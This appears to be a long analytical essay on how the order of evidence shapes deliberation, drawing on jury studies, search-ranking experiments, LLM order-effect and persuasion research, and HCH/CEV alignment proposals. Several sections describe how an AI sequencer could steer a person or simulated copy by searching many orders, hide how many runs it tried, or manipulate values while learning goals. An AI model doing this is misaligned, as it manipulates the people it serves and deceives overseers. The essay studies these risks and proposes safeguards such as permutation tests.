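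Goodin and Niemeyer found that the jurors' attitudes changed more during the information phase than during the formal discussion that followed. They think the information phase involved a lot of "deliberation within", or weighing arguments privately. They also think theorists of democracy have focused too much on talking. Three later two-day citizens' juries on wind farms in Scotland showed a similar pattern.

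The person with 365 readings deliberates entirely in this way, so the finding suggests that they could change their mind a great deal without talking to anyone. It doesn't show that the order of the evidence mattered. The jury received information first, and people may change their minds most at the start of any process, when everything is new. A jury that began with discussion might have changed most during the discussion. The jury also had only twelve members, who all went through the same programme.

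The New Haven study provides a little evidence against the idea that whatever comes first has the most influence. Participants moved towards tax sharing by 0.31 if they discussed it in the first session and by 0.32 if they discussed it later. The 0.32 figure includes Sunday's session, so the comparison isn't exact. The study also can't separate the effects of learning from those of discussion, because every session combined small groups with questions to experts.

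### The order of witnesses

Citizens' juries, and the larger citizens' assemblies that some governments now use, resemble the simulated year more closely than committees do. Organizers select witnesses, decide who speaks when, and set the day members give a verdict. They usually try to balance the two sides, but one side still has to speak first.

When a jury of 14 South Australians considered whether country-of-origin labels on food let shoppers make informed choices, most thought so at the start and most disagreed by the end. Their opinions fluctuated in between, particularly after they heard from expert witnesses and after they deliberated, so the organizers might have got a different verdict if they had asked for it at another point. But a single jury hears its witnesses in only one order, so we can't tell whether reversing that order would have changed the jurors' conclusion.

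Laboratory studies of individuals suggest two ways the order of witnesses could matter. Miller and Campbell's results suggest that the second side will have an advantage if members hear its witnesses a month after the other side's and then vote straight away. Organizers can avoid this by having opposing witnesses appear together, as the New Haven panels did. Surveying members between sessions may also influence them, since the homeopathy experiments found an order effect only when people gave a rating partway through. The New Haven participants filled in a questionnaire after their first session, which could have affected their final views.

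Members could also correct each other, while a lone reader has no one to correct them. A juror swayed by the first witness might sit beside one swayed by the last. But if all the jurors heard the witnesses in the same order, that order may have pushed most of them the same way, and discussion could make them more confident in a view they share for the same bad reason.

Organizers could test for order effects by playing recorded testimony to the small groups in different orders, then asking for members' opinions before the groups meet. The New Haven study shows that such an experiment needn't withhold information from anyone, because everyone hears the same material in the end. If groups that heard the witnesses in different orders disagreed, the assembly would know this before it voted, and its members could discuss why.

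## Studies of AI systems that order information or deliberate themselves

Organizers of a citizens' assembly would need some effort to present its witnesses in different orders, but a search engine or chat assistant can easily show every user a different order. Researchers can therefore compare orders on thousands of people, with the AI system as the sequencer. They can also give the material to a language model and see how the order affects its answers. This second kind of study answers a different question, because the model is the deliberator, as it would be if it stood in for a person or simulated a copy of one.

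### Search rankings and undecided voters

Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson studied computer rankings years before chat assistants became common. They reported five experiments in *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* (2015), which Epstein (2023) attached to testimony for the US Senate. The first four used an election that Americans knew little about, the 2010 Australian contest between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott. Participants read a short biography of each candidate and said whom they would vote for. They then spent up to 15 minutes with an imitation search engine and answered again. Everyone could open the same 30 web pages, ranked in one of three ways: from most favourable to Gillard to most favourable to Abbott, the reverse, or in an order that favoured neither.

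The fourth experiment had 2,100 participants from all 50 states. Epstein and Robertson swapped the results in third and 28th place to make the bias harder to notice.

| Ranking | Chose Gillard before searching | Chose Gillard after searching |
|---|---|---|
| Favours Gillard | 45% | 70% |
| Favours neither | 48% | 54% |
| Favours Abbott | 45% | 33% |

Opposite rankings of the same pages produced a gap of 37 percentage points. About 91 per cent of the people who saw a biased ranking showed no sign of noticing the bias. The 120 who did notice shifted slightly further, but the group was so small that the difference could be due to chance.

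Order alone did not produce this gap, because the ranking also largely determined which pages people read. Participants searched for about five minutes on average, which would allow ten seconds for each page if they opened all 30. In the earlier experiments, where Epstein and Robertson reported time by page, people spent most of their time on the first page of results. They could also stop whenever they liked. The order of the 365 readings would have the same effect on someone who tires after 100 days.

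### How large the effect of rankings is

Epstein and Robertson's main measure, which they call *vote manipulation power*, is easy to misread. It is the percentage increase in total votes for the favoured candidate across both biased groups. In the fourth experiment, that total rose from 701 to 961, or by 37.1 per cent. They describe this figure as the proportion of undecided voters whom a ranking can sway, but 260 extra votes among 1,400 people is 19 per cent.

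Zweig, in *Watching the watchers*, objects that the measure adds together the effects of two opposite manipulations, whereas anyone rigging a real election would favour one candidate. With three candidates, the measure can exceed 100 per cent. In a two-way race that starts level, however, it equals the margin by which the favoured candidate would win, as *The Video Manipulation Effect (VME)* explains, because each person who switches takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other.

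The fifth experiment better shows what happens when people already know something about the question. Its 2,150 participants were Indian voters who had not yet voted in the 2014 national election and who knew the three main candidates well. Zweig calculates that each ranking won its candidate between 2 and 4 per cent of the people who saw it. He traces the shifts of "20% or more" claimed in the paper's abstract to an analysis of the Indian data that left out the participants who moved away from the favoured candidate. Epstein has often said that rankings can shift 80 per cent of some groups. That figure comes from moderate Republicans in the fourth experiment, one of many subgroups that he and Robertson examined. Zweig warns that anyone who tests enough small groups will find a large effect in one by chance.

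Later experiments have found similar effects on unfamiliar topics. Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017) repeated the study with participants in 39 countries and measured a vote manipulation power of 39.0 per cent. Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people’s opinions about anything at all?*, tested people without strong opinions on artificial intelligence, fracking, or whether people are born gay. They found increases of 25.0, 30.9 and 17.8 per cent, respectively, on the same kind of measure. For artificial intelligence, that was 31 more people out of 246 on the favoured side. The data on the first two topics were collected in 2016. Epstein led all of this work, and it would be more convincing if unconnected researchers had produced the same results.

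*The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, another paper in the series, offers an explanation of why rankings have so much influence. Most searches are for simple facts, such as a state capital, and the right answer is nearly always at the top, so people learn to trust high-ranking results. They then extend that trust to questions that have no simple answer. If this is right, people treat the order as evidence, usually with good reason. A sequencer who takes over a trusted ranking can exploit the trust it earned on simple factual questions.

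### AI summaries and the sources they summarize

Experiments on AI-written summaries come closer to isolating the effect of order. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) gave 278 people real descriptions of four products sold on Amazon (a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags). For each product, participants then saw either an AI summary of customers' opinions followed by some individual reviews, or the reviews first. The summary and the reviews could each be positive or negative, so they sometimes conflicted. Participants rated the product after every step. By the end, they had seen everything in either order, as the person in the simulated year would have.

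Wang and colleagues found that order mattered more than anything else they varied. Summaries had more influence when they came before the reviews, while reviews had about the same influence in either position. They interpret this as anchoring on the first source. Reviews could overturn an opinion formed from a summary, but not the reverse.

That asymmetry limits what a sequencer could do. If the reviews completely overrode the summary when they came second, a person would end up agreeing with the reviews in both orders, and only their opinion halfway through would differ. Putting the summary first increases its influence only to the extent that the reviews don't undo its effect. A sequencer would need to know which sources can override others, and putting the preferred source first would not always be enough.

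The design may also have increased the effect. Participants stated an opinion after each source, and in the homeopathy experiments an order effect appeared only among people who had given a rating partway through. The task took about ten minutes and concerned a purchase for an imaginary friend, so most participants probably had little reason to reconsider. Their own accounts would not have revealed the influence, because they consistently called the reviews more helpful, even when the summary had moved them further.

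The effect of position is smaller in a study of public issues. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people imitation search pages on four disputed health topics. Some pages had no AI summary, and the others had one at the top or in the middle that stressed either benefits or harms. The summaries moved attitudes towards the side they stressed by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Moving a summary from the middle to the top added 0.17 standard deviations if it stressed harms and 0.10 if it stressed benefits, though the second increase could be due to chance. Position had no clear effect on what people intended to do or which policies they supported.

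Even this small effect may not come from order, because people may skim or never reach a summary placed halfway down a page. To rule this out, the researchers would have had to make everyone read the whole page, as Wang and colleagues did with their summaries and reviews.

### Conversations with an assistant

A chat assistant has more freedom than a search page because it can choose each message after reading the person's reply. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) cites work by Hackenburg, Durmus, Salvi and their colleagues in which model-written arguments rated about as well as human ones. Xu and colleagues cite other research in which messages tailored to the individual persuaded people more than generic ones.

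None of these comparisons isolates the effect of order. A model and a human given the same topic write different arguments, and a tailored message contains different words from a generic one. To measure the effect of order, an experimenter would have to give people the same messages in different sequences. This is hard to do in a real conversation, because the assistant's second message responds to what the person said about the first, and the two might no longer make sense if swapped.

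The order of an assistant's tasks could matter too. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people work with a simulated assistant on grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures. The assistant's accuracy was fixed within each task but differed between tasks. When people rated the assistant 10 points more accurate at the end of one task, they rated it 3 or 4 points higher at the start of the next. How much they relied on it depended mainly on how accurate they thought it was.

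An assistant could therefore begin with jobs it does well and recommend readings on a moral question afterwards, when the person was readier to accept its suggestions. Biswas and colleagues didn't test this, but they found that people who saw results adjusted their trust only about half as much as Bayes' rule recommends. This is close to the behavior of a receiver in Azrieli and Das's model who always moves halfway, so that the final belief depends on the order of information. People may not revise their moral views at the same rate as their trust in software, but the figure suggests that such a receiver is plausible.

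### How well a system can steer a human reader

These experiments show that order can affect human readers, but they provide less evidence that a system can predict its effect on a particular person. Partway through the Indian experiment, Epstein and Robertson made small changes to the rankings on the advice of a local consultant. Vote manipulation power rose from 9.5 to 12.3 per cent. The uncertainty ranges of the two figures overlap, and the second group took part later in the campaign, so the changes may not have caused the rise. Epstein and Robertson suggest that a search company could continuously poll voters and adjust its results, much as advertisers do to increase clicks.

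A company that adjusts rankings in this way learns what works on average. It can't learn what the same voter would have concluded from a different ranking, because the voter has already seen the first one. Knowing the average effect helps win an election, where a few extra votes in a hundred may decide the result, but it is much less useful to someone who needs a particular verdict from one person's simulated year.

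The system's control over a human reader is also incomplete, because people can open the last result first, or close the page and ask a friend, though many seem not to. The participants in the American online experiment could have reached the pages favouring the other candidate with a few clicks, and a third of them would have had to do so to close much of the gap between the rankings. This kind of control depends on the reader having little time or interest. Someone who had agreed to spend a year on a question, and could see the whole list of readings, would be harder to steer.

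### A model that reads the same evidence in different orders

A language model that serves as the deliberator has fewer ways to depart from the set order of information. In *Elicitation Matters*, Lei and Cooper (2026) tested how order affects a language model, using a task unrelated to values. The model had to guess the shape of a hidden curve from points on it. It saw one point, then two, and so on up to 20. At each stage, Lei and Cooper asked it for the curve's height at 41 places and measured its confidence by the probability it gave to the digits of its answer.

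The researchers used six kinds of curve, such as straight lines and bell shapes, with ten examples of each. For every example, they revealed the same 20 points in three orders: most informative first, least informative first, and random. They also gave the points to a *Gaussian process*, a statistical method that starts with a probability distribution over possible curves and updates it by Bayes' rule. If its settings are fixed, a Gaussian process must give the same final answer whatever the order of the points.

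Unlike the Gaussian process, the language model could give different final answers when the points came in a different order. Its confidence also fell as the first few points arrived and rose again later, whereas the Gaussian process only became more certain. The fall came earlier when the most informative points came first. When they came last, the model stayed confident for longer in predictions it had hardly revised.

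Forgetting can't explain the difference, because the model had all the points so far in front of it whenever it answered. It also had no earlier conclusions to defend, unlike the person in List's model, because Lei and Cooper asked for each height separately and the model did not see its previous answers. A deliberator of this kind could make no judgments until it had read all 365 texts, and their order might still affect its verdict.

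The result has limits as evidence about deliberation. Lei and Cooper asked for a number straight away, without letting the model reason in writing first. A model that could list the points, sort them and check its answer might be much less sensitive to their order. They report accuracy and confidence, which don't measure how often two orders would lead to opposite answers to a yes-or-no question. Their task also differs from a moral question such as whether eating meat is wrong, because anyone can check a guess about a curve.

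Lei and Cooper also added a false point to the sequence, either halfway through or next to last. They placed it where the Gaussian process was most confident, to make it as surprising as possible. The model's accuracy dropped sharply in both cases, and it recovered less when the false point came next to last, because little true evidence remained to outweigh it.

### When earlier answers constrain later ones

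In a related experiment, Lei and Cooper gave six models only two points on a curve and asked for the other heights either in separate questions or as a list in one response. When a model writes a list, each number becomes part of its input and affects the next.

The single responses produced smoother and more coherent curves, but they were less likely to fit the two points known to be true. In effect, the model gave its own earlier answers priority over this evidence, like the person in the national service example who ended up denying that service reduces crime.

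Lei and Cooper warned the models that many curves could fit so few points. When they asked about each height separately, the warning led models to give a wider range of answers where the evidence left the most room for doubt. It had much less effect on models that wrote the whole list at once. The models presumably understood the warning equally well in both cases, but those writing the whole list still followed their own first numbers.

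The models also described their own tendencies unreliably. When Lei and Cooper asked for a description of the curve instead of its heights, a model whose predictions rose steadily sometimes answered that the pattern was unclear, and in one case that it was falling. Asking a model how the order of its readings affected it may therefore be less reliable than giving it the same readings in a different order and comparing the results.

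### Judges and debates

The simplest version of that comparison involves two items. Developers often use a language model to judge which of two answers is better. If the judge prefers an answer because it comes first or second, it has *position bias*. Suppose a judge picks A when A comes first and B when B comes first. Anyone who runs both orders will see the disagreement and can count the result as a tie or ask a person to decide.

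Running the judge on both orders detects the bias but doesn't show which answer is better. If the verdict changes with the order in 30 cases out of 100, the developer has 70 usable verdicts and 30 undecided cases. The method also quickly becomes impractical as answers are added, since even five answers have 120 orders. With 365 readings, a tester could try only a tiny sample of the orders, and a sequencer could look for an effective order outside that sample.

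The effect of order is harder to isolate in debates between AI systems. If two models argue before a judge, the tester can run the debate twice, with a different side starting each time. But the second speaker can answer the first, so the speeches will change too. A difference between the two verdicts could come from the judge's response to position or from the second speaker's chance to rebut. To separate these, the tester would have to fix the speeches in advance, which would prevent the models from responding to each other.

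### Persuading a model over several turns

An AI sequencer might also learn to plan, for example by holding back its best argument until the reader is ready for it. Cheng and You tested this with language models as both senders and receivers. The sender had to move the receiver towards a claim taken from earlier collections of debates and arguments. The receiver stated its view on a seven-point scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support" after either one message or three rounds of conversation. The receiver in the main experiment was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model.

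| Sender | Average gain after one round | Average gain after three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 | 1.27 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.42 |

Newer models have replaced all of these, so the scores matter less than the pattern. DeepSeek-R1 gained more than five times as much in three rounds as in one. Cheng and You take this as evidence that models become much more persuasive when they can adapt their strategy as they go.

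The comparison doesn't establish that the senders planned. Three rounds contain more arguments than one, and the receiver has to state its view more often. The weakest sender in the table gained about ten times as much over three rounds as over one, which suggests that some of the increase comes from the longer conversation rather than from skill. The result also depended heavily on the receiver. When DeepSeek-R1 tried to persuade Mistral-7B instead, it gained 1.48 in one round and 1.81 in three, so most of the movement came from the first message.

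Cheng and You also looked for planning in the messages. They found that larger models' messages became less similar to one another as a conversation went on, and interpreted this as adaptive disclosure. But a sender that only avoided repeating itself would produce the same pattern. A more direct test would be to deliver the same three messages to a fresh receiver in a different order and see whether the gain fell.

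They then trained a smaller sender, Llama-3.2-3B, by rewarding it when it moved the receiver. Its gain over three rounds rose from 0.21 to 0.38. Its gain also rose with receivers it had not trained against, from 1.34 to as much as 1.67 with Mistral-7B but only from 0.80 to 0.87 with Qwen2.5-7B. As they describe the training, each attempt ended after one message and one response, so the sender had no direct incentive to give up an immediate gain for a later one. The training therefore could not show whether a model can learn to plan the order of information.

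The receivers in these experiments were language models, so the experiments didn't directly measure how people change their minds. Cheng and You had 45 people assess the receiver's reactions in 149 of the conversations, and reported that the receiver generally moved in a reasonable direction and by a reasonable amount. This is some evidence that the receivers weren't behaving absurdly. But people can find a reaction reasonable without having it themselves, and receivers that differ as much as Llama and Mistral can't both accurately represent the same person.

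### Searching for an order by rerunning a copy

Someone who chooses the order of a model's readings can restore the model to its starting state, give it the readings in a new order, and compare the verdicts, so they don't need to rely on a theory of persuasion. Lei and Cooper did this for ordinary scientific purposes, showing the same model the same 20 points in three orders. Testing several orders on people requires a different person for each order, because a person can read a text for the first time only once.

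Suppose that only one order in 1,000 would lead a copy of the person in the simulated year to oppose a ban on raising animals for food. A human sequencer who chose one order without knowing which orders worked would almost certainly fail. A sequencer with a computer could run 3,000 copies through different random orders and have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that worked, without understanding why it did. For a copy, the sequencer can therefore meet the condition of being able to predict the effects of order by having enough computing time.

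A methodical search could do better than random trials. The sequencer could try each of the 365 readings first, ask the copy which way it leans after each, and keep the one that moves it furthest in the desired direction. It could then save the copy's state after that reading, try each of the remaining 364 as the second, and continue until all are placed. This would take 66,795 trials of one reading each, as much reading as 183 complete simulated years. The method could still miss the best order, because a reading that helps in January might weaken the effect of a stronger one in March.

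The questions asked during this search would not affect the later deliberation, unlike the ratings in the homeopathy experiments. The sequencer can save the deliberator's state, ask a question, record the answer, delete the copy that answered, and continue from the saved state, so the copy that goes on to the next reading has never heard the question.

In such a search, chance results could look like effects of order. Language models' answers usually vary somewhat at random, so the same order can produce different verdicts. If a copy opposes the ban in 5 per cent of runs whatever it reads first, then trying 100 orders once each will yield about five successes, none of them caused by order. The sequencer can discover this by running those five orders again. But if nobody requires it to report how many runs it made, it can present one of the chance successes as the person's considered verdict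 without having found an order that works.

An order found in this way is most dangerous if the copy's own verdict is the one that counts. If the aim is to steer a living person, the search is only as reliable as the copy is accurate. Cheng and You's results suggest caution, since the same sender had over six times as much success in one round with Mistral-7B as with Llama-3.1-8B. An order chosen because it worked on one model might have little effect on the other, and the two models are presumably more like each other than either is like a human. A detailed simulation of a particular person could be much more accurate, and coherent extrapolated volition would need one anyway.

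The sequencer can have nearly complete control over a copy, unless the copy has tools to search for other material. A person who knew that a sequencer had tried thousands of orders could infer that theirs was probably chosen for its effect and trust their conclusion less. But each copy starts from the same saved state, so it doesn't remember the other runs and can't know how many there were unless somebody tells it.

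## Who sets the order in HCH and extrapolated volition, and what would limit that power

Hugh, the human at the top of HCH, writes his own questions and decides when he has heard enough. This makes HCH look safer than a year of readings in an order somebody else chose. How much safer it is depends on who else controls the order of information between Hugh getting a question and answering it.

### One question through HCH

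Suppose someone asks Hugh whether the law should ban raising animals for food. He doesn't know, so he splits the question into easier ones, such as which farm animals can suffer, what a ban would do to farmers, and whether people can stay healthy without meat. He gives the first question to the machine, which in effect passes it to a copy of Hugh. That copy sends questions about mammals, birds and fish to further copies. The copy asked about fish looks up some studies and writes a paragraph. The first copy uses it to write a paragraph for Hugh, who reads it and decides what to ask next.

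The questions have to get easier as Hugh and his copies pass them down. If Hugh passed his question on unchanged, every copy would do the same, and nobody would answer it.

There are at least five points at which someone or something chooses an order:

| Point in the process | Who or what chooses | What the choice affects |
|---|---|---|
| Hugh sends out his questions | Hugh | Which answer shapes his later questions |
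| A copy splits its question | The copy | The same, one level down |
| A copy looks something up | The search tool | Which studies the copy reads first |
| A copy writes its answer | The copy, or an AI system standing in for it | Which point opens the paragraph |
| Several answers are ready at once | The software running the process | Which answer Hugh reads first |

Hugh controls only the first of these directly. The copies share his intentions, so they are unlikely to plot against him, but they also share his habits. If Hugh tends to ask about harms before benefits, so will every copy. Christiano makes a similar point about arguments that could turn a helpful person against the group. Having ten copies of the same person check such an argument gives no protection, because it will persuade all ten.

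The fourth point matters most in practice, because nobody can run an unlimited number of copies. Christiano describes versions that people might be able to build. In one, an AI system predicts what Hugh would say after consulting that same system. In another, called max-HCH, the system gives the answer Hugh would rate most highly after consulting it. A pure predictor would order a paragraph as Hugh would, but a max-HCH system would use whatever order earned the best rating, and might learn that Hugh prefers answers that open by confirming what he has just read. It would then be a sequencer with its own goal. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turns a related idea into a training method, which combines solutions to easier problems into a training signal for harder ones. A system trained this way could learn an order of questioning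 from its examples and keep using it where nobody checks.

Christiano hopes to protect the group by cutting questions into very small pieces, so that nobody has to consider anything as complicated as the original question. He defines an *attack* as a sequence of messages that makes a person stop cooperating. If every piece is simpler than the simplest successful attack, no copy will encounter one. Small pieces should also limit the effect of order, since someone who reads only two sentences can read them in only two orders.

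But the order in which a copy reads can change its verdict even when it is cooperating honestly, so this kind of steering isn't an attack in Christiano's sense. Groups also do some tasks less well when no member sees the whole. Christiano accepts that this is true of translating a French sentence, and it may be true of weighing animals' suffering against farmers' losses. If so, someone, probably Hugh, will have to read all the answers in some order and consider them together.

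### What a fresh copy doesn't remember

Each copy starts out as Hugh was before he began, and knows only the question it is asked. Suppose Hugh has already concluded that young people's freedom rules out national service. If he then asks a copy whether national service reduces crime, the copy has no earlier conclusion to defend, and answers as Hugh would have at the start. As long as Hugh words each question the same way, the order of the questions can't change the copies' answers.

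Copies that considered the five propositions about national service separately would accept all five, and Hugh would then have to reconcile five answers that cannot all be true. Unlike the copies, he remembers what he has already decided. If he settles each point as its answer arrives, he is back on a decision path, and the order of the answers can determine his verdict.

Hugh would do better to leave the answers unread until he has all of them, then ask a new copy to compare the consistent positions. List notes that a decision path can rank propositions by the weight a person gives them rather than by when the person considers them. Hugh could write down at the start which kinds of claim should give way to others, and apply that ranking whatever order the answers arrive in.

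Hugh can also pass his commitments down to his copies by accident, for example by asking, "Given that young people should be free to choose, is national service justified?" Sometimes the copies need this context. One participant in a discussion of HCH suggested sending each copy the whole chain of questions so far, so that it could notice if the group was going in circles, but a copy that has read the chain no longer comes to its question fresh.

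Freshness also has a drawback, which can be seen in a survey that AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong describes in *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable*. In 1950, when Americans were asked first whether communist journalists could report freely from the United States, 36 per cent agreed. Asked next about American journalists in the Soviet Union, 66 per cent agreed. When the questions came in the reverse order, 90 per cent supported the American journalists and 73 per cent supported the communist ones.

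A fresh copy of one of these people would see only one question and answer it as if it came first. So 36 per cent would support the communist journalists and 90 per cent the American ones, a gap of 54 points, compared with 30 and 17 in the two real orders. People who had already answered one question probably felt some pressure to treat both countries alike. Copies that never saw the other question wouldn't feel that pressure, so removing the effect of order would also remove a reason to be fair.

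### The order of changes in extrapolated volition

Under Yudkowsky's definition of CEV, a person would know more, think faster, become who they wish to be, and grow up further with others. The definition does not specify the order of these changes, and the order could matter.

Suppose Fred wishes he were less squeamish and has never seen inside a slaughterhouse. If the AI first makes him the person he wishes to be and then shows him a slaughterhouse, he may watch calmly and see nothing wrong. If it shows him the slaughterhouse first, he may decide that his squeamishness was a kind of compassion and no longer want to lose it. Both versions of Fred know the same facts and have become the person they wished to be. If K adds knowledge to a person and W makes them who they wish to be, W(K(Fred)) can differ from K(W(Fred)).

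Four changes can come in 24 orders. The AI could instead make a little of each change in rotation, but someone would have to decide how much learning goes with each step of self-improvement. If the learning were slow enough, Fred would lose his squeamishness before he saw anything that might make him value it. Two AIs that used different orders would therefore compute different things, even if both designers called the result CEV. The programmers set the part of the order they write down, and the AI has to settle the rest. It must also decide whom Fred meets first as he grows up together with everyone else.

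The AI also learns about Fred in some order. *The overfitting utility problem for value learning AIs* describes how an AI could misread a person who gives inconsistent answers. It could make the answers consistent by treating the question itself, a pattern of vibrations in the air, as part of what the person has preferences about. If Fred favoured a ban after one order of readings and opposed it after another, such an AI might conclude that he wants a ban only in worlds where he read the farmer's memoir last. One suggested remedy is for the AI to learn early how to handle human irrationality, so a good result could depend on the order in which the AI learns.

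According to *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*, this kind of extrapolation stops when a person's morality is consistent by its own standards and the person no longer wants to change it. This is a further problem because many very different moralities could meet that condition, which doesn't refer to the values the person began with. *Values determined by "stopping" properties* describes Armstrong's story of a somewhat altruistic being that ends up destroying all life after a series of perfectly rational self-improvements. The being approves of every step, much as a majority of the households did with every move of the well.

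Armstrong has also remarked that if everyone's extrapolation ended at one of a few points, the process would have influenced the outcome more than people's starting values did. Someone replied that such convergence might instead mean that objective morality exists. Similarly, if different orders of information led to the same result, that would show that the order made little difference, but a fault in the process could still have affected the result in every case.

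### How a helpful AI could end up steering

AI safety writer Wei Dai thinks that an AI could corrupt people's values while trying to help them. Machine-learning systems have *adversarial examples*, inputs that cause serious mistakes, such as a slightly altered photograph that a system labels as the wrong object. Dai sees no reason to think human values are free of this weakness. An AI that looks for whatever a person most wants or likes could in effect be searching for adversarial examples. The same could happen if an AI tried thousands of orders on a copy of Hugh and kept the one that left him most certain of his verdict. That order might be the one that taught him most, or the one that best exploited a flaw in his thinking.

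Dai also expects some people to use AI systems to deliberately change other people's values, and thinks attackers have an advantage because they can easily check whether a target has accepted the new values. This means an AI can learn to change values by practising. Defenders have to tell manipulation from useful discussion, and nobody knows how to test for that. Cutting a person off from all outside contact would keep manipulation out, but would also stop their moral development.

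Another researcher replied that people can reason explicitly and should often notice when they are being tricked. Dai accepts that this often protects people from manipulation by other humans but doubts that it would protect them from a more powerful attempt. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study of philosophers gives this doubt some support. A minute or two of reflection did not reduce the effect of order, even though nobody had searched for an order that would affect those philosophers in particular.

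Armstrong doubts that anyone can draw a line between explanation and manipulation, which a defender would need to do. *How much can value learning be disentangled* points out that a well-meaning AI explaining something would simplify, leave out details and emphasize whatever helped people understand, and that a clever manipulator uses the same techniques. By choosing the order of true facts, an AI could manipulate people while telling them "the whole truth as well as nothing but the truth". An AI rewarded for leaving people with a better understanding of the situation would still be aiming at a particular state of mind, which is close to what we wanted to prevent.

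A reader objected that teachers seem to measure understanding well enough. An AI could also choose each fact by how useful it would be to the person, given their present beliefs and preferences, without aiming at any state of mind. This rule for ordering information wouldn't mention the verdict.

Another reader gave an example in which better understanding leads to a worse choice. Someone believes that two slot machines pay 1 and 2 on average, when they really pay 1/2 and 2/3. They rightly prefer the second. If they see many true results from the second machine, they learn that it pays only 2/3 and switch to the first, which they still think pays 1, so they win less on average. Results from the first machine would correct the mistake, so whoever orders the results can do harm only if the person has to choose before seeing the first machine's results.

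Consent doesn't solve the problem either. Armstrong (2017), in *New circumstances, new values?*, observes that most people see nothing wrong with a pleasant ten-minute conversation with someone they disagree with, but object to brainwashing. With a capable enough AI, such a conversation could be brainwashing. Someone who lets an assistant choose their readings may not realize how much they have agreed to.

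An AI may also have a motive to steer because of how it learns its goals. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes a conflict between learning future values and following current ones, which gives an agent a reason to manipulate the learning. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) finds that such manipulation can arise when an agent learns its goal and pursues it at the same time. For example, an AI that scores well by satisfying Fred could gain by ordering his readings so that he forms wishes that are easier to satisfy.

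### Random orders and the permutation test

The simplest safeguard is to draw the order at random, so that the sequencer can't aim at a verdict. Someone other than the sequencer should make the draw, and only once, because a sequencer who could quietly redraw could keep going until it got an order it liked. A random order prevents steering but not path dependence. If 30 per cent of orders lead to a ban, the person has a 30 per cent chance of supporting one, and nobody who sees only the verdict will know that it depended on the draw.

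Running several copies would reveal this. In a *permutation test*, each copy gets the same material in a different random order, and the tester compares the verdicts. The following figures are illustrative arithmetic and don't come from a study. Suppose that a copy always gives the same verdict for the same order, and that a share p of the orders flip the usual verdict. The chance that n random runs include at least one flip is

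1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of orders that flip the verdict | Chance that 59 runs find one | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 0.6% | 29,956 |

If 59 runs all give the same verdict, the tester has good evidence that fewer than one order in 20 flips it, but almost no evidence about whether one in 10,000 does. Ten items have 3,628,800 possible orders, so if one in 10,000 flips the verdict, about 363 orders do. A sequencer trying orders at random would need about 10,000 runs on average to find one, and a sequencer that tried every order would be certain to find one.

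The tester should therefore get the sequencer's verdict first and then compare it with verdicts from random orders, rather than run the test first, conclude that order doesn't matter, and let the sequencer choose the order for the real deliberation. If the sequencer has used one of the 363 unusual orders, a single random run has a 99.99 per cent chance of disagreeing with its verdict. Rarer orders of this kind are harder to find, but a random run is even more likely to expose them.

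The test becomes less practical as the number of items grows. Christiano thinks researchers could check 100 million random questions for attacks on a careful person, and he would feel fairly safe if they found none. He would feel unsafe relying on 10^30 questions being free of attacks. Ten items have far fewer than 100 million possible orders, but the 365 readings have more than 10^778, which is far more than 10^30. His estimate also assumes that someone can write a question in about 30 seconds, whereas each run of the simulated year takes a simulated year. If a copy's answers vary at random, the tester also has to run each order several times. The two-order check on language-model judges shows that the test can work on a small scale, but it can't be run on a living person at all.

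### Withholding a verdict when orders disagree

If the copies disagree, a machine could decline to act on any of their verdicts. A reader of *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable* recalls a legend that the ancient Sumerians reconsidered their sober decisions while drunk and their drunken decisions while sober, and acted only on those that both selves approved. (Herodotus told much the same story about the Persians.)

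This rule hinders a sequencer who wants a ban, because the ban has to win under every order tested, but it helps one who wants to prevent a ban. If the rule requires unanimity and interested parties may submit orders for testing, an opponent needs only one order, out of 3,628,800, that leads a copy to reject the ban. The tester can prevent this by testing only randomly chosen orders and requiring, say, 95 per cent agreement.

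The rule would still leave many disputed questions undecided, as would the supermajority rules that List considers for groups. If animal farming were one of those questions, it would remain legal because it is legal now, even if most of the copies voted to ban it.

### Advocates who take turns

Another safeguard is to give each side an advocate and have them alternate. The farmers' advocate could answer the slaughterhouse memoir the next day instead of a month later. Miller and Campbell's experiment gives some reason to expect this to help, at least if the verdict follows soon after. The person would also know what each advocate wanted, and could become suspicious if one opened with something weak.

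But one advocate has to go first, and that could decide the verdict of someone who discounts evidence against their current leaning. Running two copies of that person, each hearing a different advocate first, would show whether this had happened. Having only two advocates also leaves out anyone with a third view. In the simulated year, neither the advocate for a ban nor the advocate for no change has a reason to argue for strict welfare rules.

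The advocates may also be unequal. Dai expects that in contests over people's values, AI systems with simple goals will have an advantage over systems representing people whose values are complex or uncertain. An advocate for a ban can use any argument that works, but an advocate for someone who is still undecided has to avoid settling the question before that person has thought it through.

### Letting the person go back and ask for more

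The sequencer has less control if the person can reopen old questions and request new material. Hugh can already do both. If an answer seems odd, he can word the question differently and give it to a fresh copy.

A right to revisit earlier judgments is less useful if the person can reopen only one at a time, as in the national service example. Rereading a text also differs from reading it first, because the person already knows what came after it. A copy can avoid this problem by restarting from its saved state with a different text.

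Requests have a similar limit, because what people ask for depends on what they have read. Someone who has never heard that fish might feel pain won't ask for the evidence against it. People may also never use their right to make requests, much as few participants in the search-engine experiments seem to have looked far down the list. Showing the person all 365 titles on the first day would at least let them see what they had not yet read.

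### Limiting what the sequencer knows or wants

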